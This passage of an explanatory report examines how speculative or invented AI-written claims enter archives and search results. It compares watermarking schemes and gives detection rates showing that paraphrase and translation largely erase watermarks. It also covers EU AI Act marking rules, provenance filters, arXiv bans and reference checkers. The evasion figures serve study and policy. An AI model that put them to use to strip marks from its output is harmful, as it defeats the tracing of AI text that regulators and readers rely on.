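The archive would keep separate indexes for fact and speculation. A historian looking for leads could search both, while the software that answers visitors' questions would search only the factual one. To move the record to the factual index, an archivist would have to attach a document, such as a payroll entry, and change the record's status. If the minutes showed that Coles resigned over pay, the archivist would mark the proposal as rejected instead of deleting it, so that nobody later mistook it for a new idea. Sui and colleagues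 called for provenance records roughly like these but did not build them.

The separation is most likely to fail when someone uses the records to write something new. Suppose a museum asks a model for a short biography based on everything in both indexes, and the model writes, "After teaching in Georgia, Coles moved to Chicago for a post at a larger school, and opened a boarding house there in 1909." The biography omits the status field and the words "may have". If somebody saves it in the factual index, the guess appears beside a true date and looks equally reliable. If an archivist later rejects the original record, the biography will still contain the guess.

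Stating the doubt in the sentence itself helps, because software that splits a record into chunks can easily separate the text from its status field. But the hedge can still be lost when the sentence is rewritten. If each rewrite had a 90% chance of keeping "may have", the phrase would have only a 59% chance of remaining after five rewrites.

Software could instead label anything a model writes after reading a speculative record as speculation until somebody checks it. This works however the text is worded, but it soon produces too many warnings. If 5% of records are speculative and a model reads 20 of them for each answer, about 64% of answers will carry the warning, and people will learn to ignore it. Labelling single claims would reduce the number of warnings, but the software would then have to work out which sentence came from which record. Leaving speculative records out of the search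 avoids the problem, which is a good reason to store them separately. None of these methods marks the text as speculative once somebody pastes it into an email.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it stays with the text when somebody copies it. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) describes an early scheme called KGW. For each new token, the software uses the token before it to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A detector that can reconstruct the lists counts the green tokens.

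If half the vocabulary is green for each token, ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A passage with 140 is 5.7 standard deviations above the average, which exceeds the threshold of 4 that Tamim and Khan used. A passage of 50 tokens with the same proportion has 35 green ones instead of the expected 25. That is only 2.8 standard deviations above the average, so the detector misses it.

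Anthropic watermarks the output of its Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when two next words are equally suitable, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about cold weather, the choice depends on a secret key and the preceding few words instead of an ordinary random number. Anyone with the key can check whether the words fit the pattern.

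The watermark can't affect the choice of word where only one word is right. Anthropic gives the example of the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", and says that factual passages therefore carry a sparser mark. This makes invented facts harder to trace. An engineer who copies only "replace the seal every 18 months" from a long answer loses nearly all of the watermark.

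### What rewriting does to the mark

*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) measured how well about a dozen watermarks survive when another model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites or translates the text. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, generated the 200-token passages. The table shows the percentage of marked passages that the detector found for four of the watermarks, with its threshold set to flag about 1% of unmarked English text.

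| Watermark | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Translated into German | Translated into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 99.9 | 42.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| KGW | 99.9 | 19.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| ATW | 100 | 64.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| DEW | 99.9 | 54.3 | 52.1 | 29.9 |

After translation, the SynthID-Text detector flagged hardly more than 1% of marked passages, about the rate at which it would flag unmarked English text by mistake. DEW, the paper's own scheme, did much better because it ties the pattern to the meaning of the words, so a synonym or a translation tends to carry a similar signal. DEW also affected the writing more. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, preferred unmarked text to DEW's by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for SynthID-Text. The researchers set the detection thresholds on English text only, so the false alarm rates in German and French may differ from 1%.

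Watermarks can become harder to detect when text is rewritten. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested three kinds of watermark that a model adds when instructed to. Detection scores fell only slightly, to between 0.93 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, when software translated the text into French and back into English. Summarising the text and expanding it again cut the scores to 0.89, 0.76 and 0.60. Summarising also removed the label from the Coles proposal.

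Tamim and Khan got far worse results with the same public software toolkit. They generated 30 watermarked texts with each scheme, and the detectors recognised only nine of the unaltered KGW texts and six of the unaltered SynthID-Text texts. When they paraphrased those 15 texts repeatedly, the detectors missed 158 of the 159 paraphrases.

Different threshold settings probably explain much of the gap. For SynthID-Text, Tamim and Khan used a fixed threshold with an "uncertain" band around it, and 80% of the watermarked texts fell inside the band. The DEW researchers set each threshold using unmarked text from the same model. Neither team tested a company's own system, so the rates for Claude or Google's Gemini could be better than both sets of figures.

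Watermark detectors can also flag text that has no watermark. Tamim and Khan's SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts (5.4%) after a model without a watermark had paraphrased them. The KGW detector flagged none of 237.

### Origin is not truth

Even a perfect detector would find only text that a particular model had processed. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a mark does not mean Claude was the original author, because people also use Claude to proofread, translate or summarise other people's work.

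Suppose a historian writes an accurate article about Coles in French, and Claude translates it into English. The translation carries a watermark because Claude chooses every word of it. Somebody else translates the biography that mentions the larger school, using a program that adds no watermark, and this removes the biography's original watermark. An archive that rejects watermarked text would turn away the accurate article and accept the invention.

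The experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that such a rule could make search results less accurate. After they had added all their merged articles, about 62% of the documents were correct. Removing the machine-written ones would have lowered that to 52%, though the search results would again have come from independent human sources, which has some value.

A Content Credential is a signed note in a file's metadata that records which tool processed the file. It follows an open standard called C2PA. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), which sets out how companies can comply with European law, encourages them to add the time, the model's version and the kind of edits made. The signature makes tampering evident, but taking a screenshot or changing the file's format can remove the note, and plain text has no metadata to hold one. The signature also doesn't verify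 the content, so a biography of Coles could carry a valid one even if she never taught in Chicago.

Watermarks can be hard to check. Each company has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't identify another company's text. In early December 2026 that detector was still in private preview, open to regulators, news organisations, researchers and certain other groups. A small archive might have no way to test what it receives, let alone for every model on the market.

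### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*.

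Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary code, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. The code calls for two kinds of mark on most files but only a watermark on plain text, and it exempts passages shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. Because detection is less reliable in plain text, the code also lets companies restrict access to their detectors to verified experts.

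Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) leave several of the routes by which invented claims spread outside the marking duty:

- Text that agents pass to one another needs no mark if no person sees it. In the four-agent chain that wrote financial reports, only the final report would need one.
- Translations count as minor editing and are exempt, although Claude marks them anyway. Summaries do need a mark.
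- Strictly technical material for a limited group of staff can be exempt if the company keeps it in-house and guards against misuse. If the invented seal interval came from an internal company system, the wiki page might qualify.
- Companies do not have to keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed.

A system built and used only for scientific research is also exempt. A tool that suggests how to fill gaps in historical lives could therefore produce unmarked text for scholars, but the duty to mark it would apply if a museum used the text in its displays.

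Readers get a visible label in fewer cases. Professional users must label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Hamit reports that checking only spelling, grammar or formatting does not count as review. But an editor who reads the Coles biography carefully, believes it and takes responsibility for it can publish it without a label, so a missing label doesn't show that anyone compared the text with a source. A label wouldn't show readers which sentences were guesses either, because Article 50 deals with the text's origin.

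### Filtering before text enters the index

Yu and colleagues propose filtering out unsupported text before search engines index it. They suggest using perplexity filters, which score how predictable a text is, and provenance graphs, which record how documents derive from one another. Either could flag text that is very fluent but credits few sources. They also suggest that search engines rank pages by relevance, accuracy and provenance together. They make these proposals in their conclusion and do not test them.

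Yu and colleagues' own falsified articles suggest how a perplexity filter could fail. The researchers told the model to keep each article fluent while changing names and numbers, so that the articles would pass statistical filters. Changing a seal interval from 12 months to 18 hardly affects how predictable the sentence is. A rule requiring more sources is also easy to satisfy with invented ones, which models produced in large numbers in the HalluHard test. The filter would have to open and read every source, which takes much longer than computing a score.

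A provenance graph looks more useful for the pump. It would trace the wiki page and the maintenance guide, which appear to be two sources that agree, to one unsourced chatbot answer, and the search engine could then count them as a single unsupported claim. The links would be difficult to get, because the engineer pasted the answer in by hand and the copy carried no record of where it came from. Archives have the opposite problem, since a genuine letter from 1906 may have no digital provenance and could be counted as unsupported too.

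Ranking by provenance is also limited because it only changes the order of the results. Suppose the software scores each page by relevance and subtracts 0.3 if the page has no known origin. The wiki page with the invented interval drops from 0.9 to 0.6, but it still ranks above the next page, which is about a different pump and scores 0.4. The system also needs a minimum standard below which it returns nothing, and a model that then responds that it has no answer. A useful test of these filters would count both the true pages they exclude and the false claims they stop.

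### Bans, reference checks and disclosure

The preprint archive arXiv can suspend authors for a year, but only with "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026). This evidence includes references to papers that do not exist and stray comments from the model, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that after the suspension, a reputable outlet must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them.

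This standard protects honest authors, but it limits the rule to errors that are easy to prove. A watermark normally wouldn't meet it, because it shows at most that a model was involved. A misreported source usually wouldn't either, because people can disagree about whether a real paper supports a claim. An author could avoid the ban by checking that every cited paper exists and still misstate what the papers found. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv may be unable to enforce it at scale.

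Another objection is that suspending a careless author doesn't stop the model from inventing references for everyone else. Authors are still a reasonable target, because they sign the paper and can search for a title in a minute. European law does regulate the companies behind the models, but Article 50 requires them to mark false references, not to prevent them.

Automated checkers could find false references before publication. In *CiteAudit* (2026), Yuan, Shi and colleagues warn that existing tools handle the messy formats of real reference lists poorly. They offer an open test set and their own detection system. According to The Decoder, the set contains 6,475 real citations and 2,967 fake ones. This 31% share of fakes is far higher than in published papers, so a tool's score on the set is a poor guide to how many of its warnings would be correct when an editor uses it.

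For example, suppose a checker catches 90% of papers with an invented reference and wrongly flags one real reference in 1,000. If each paper has 40 references, it will wrongly flag about 4% of papers whose references are all real. If 100 of 10,000 submissions contain an invented reference, the checker will flag 90 of them and about 390 of the other 9,900, so only 19% of the flagged papers will contain an invented reference. Even at the Lancet audit's 91% accuracy, a ban based on the software alone would punish some innocent authors.

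The Lancet team also wants journals to deal with papers already in print, since publishers had acted on very few of those it identified. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* lists the team's proposals, which include checking references before peer review, screening published papers, adding information about integrity problems to article records, and giving fabricated references their own category in research integrity databases. Review articles would be a sensible place to start, because doctors' guidelines often rely on them and their rate of fabricated references was 57% higher than that of other papers.

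The information in article records would matter most for retrieval, because software could read it before using a paper as a source. This would work only if copies of the paper also carried the notice. A correction on the journal's website does not change a passage that a company indexed last year unless the company updates its index.

Since 2023, some US judges have ordered lawyers to disclose their use of AI or to certify that a person checked the output. Certification is more useful, because a statement that a lawyer used AI does not show which of 30 cited cases is invented. People who represent themselves account for most known incidents, and they may never have heard of the order. The court or the opposing side still has to look up each case.
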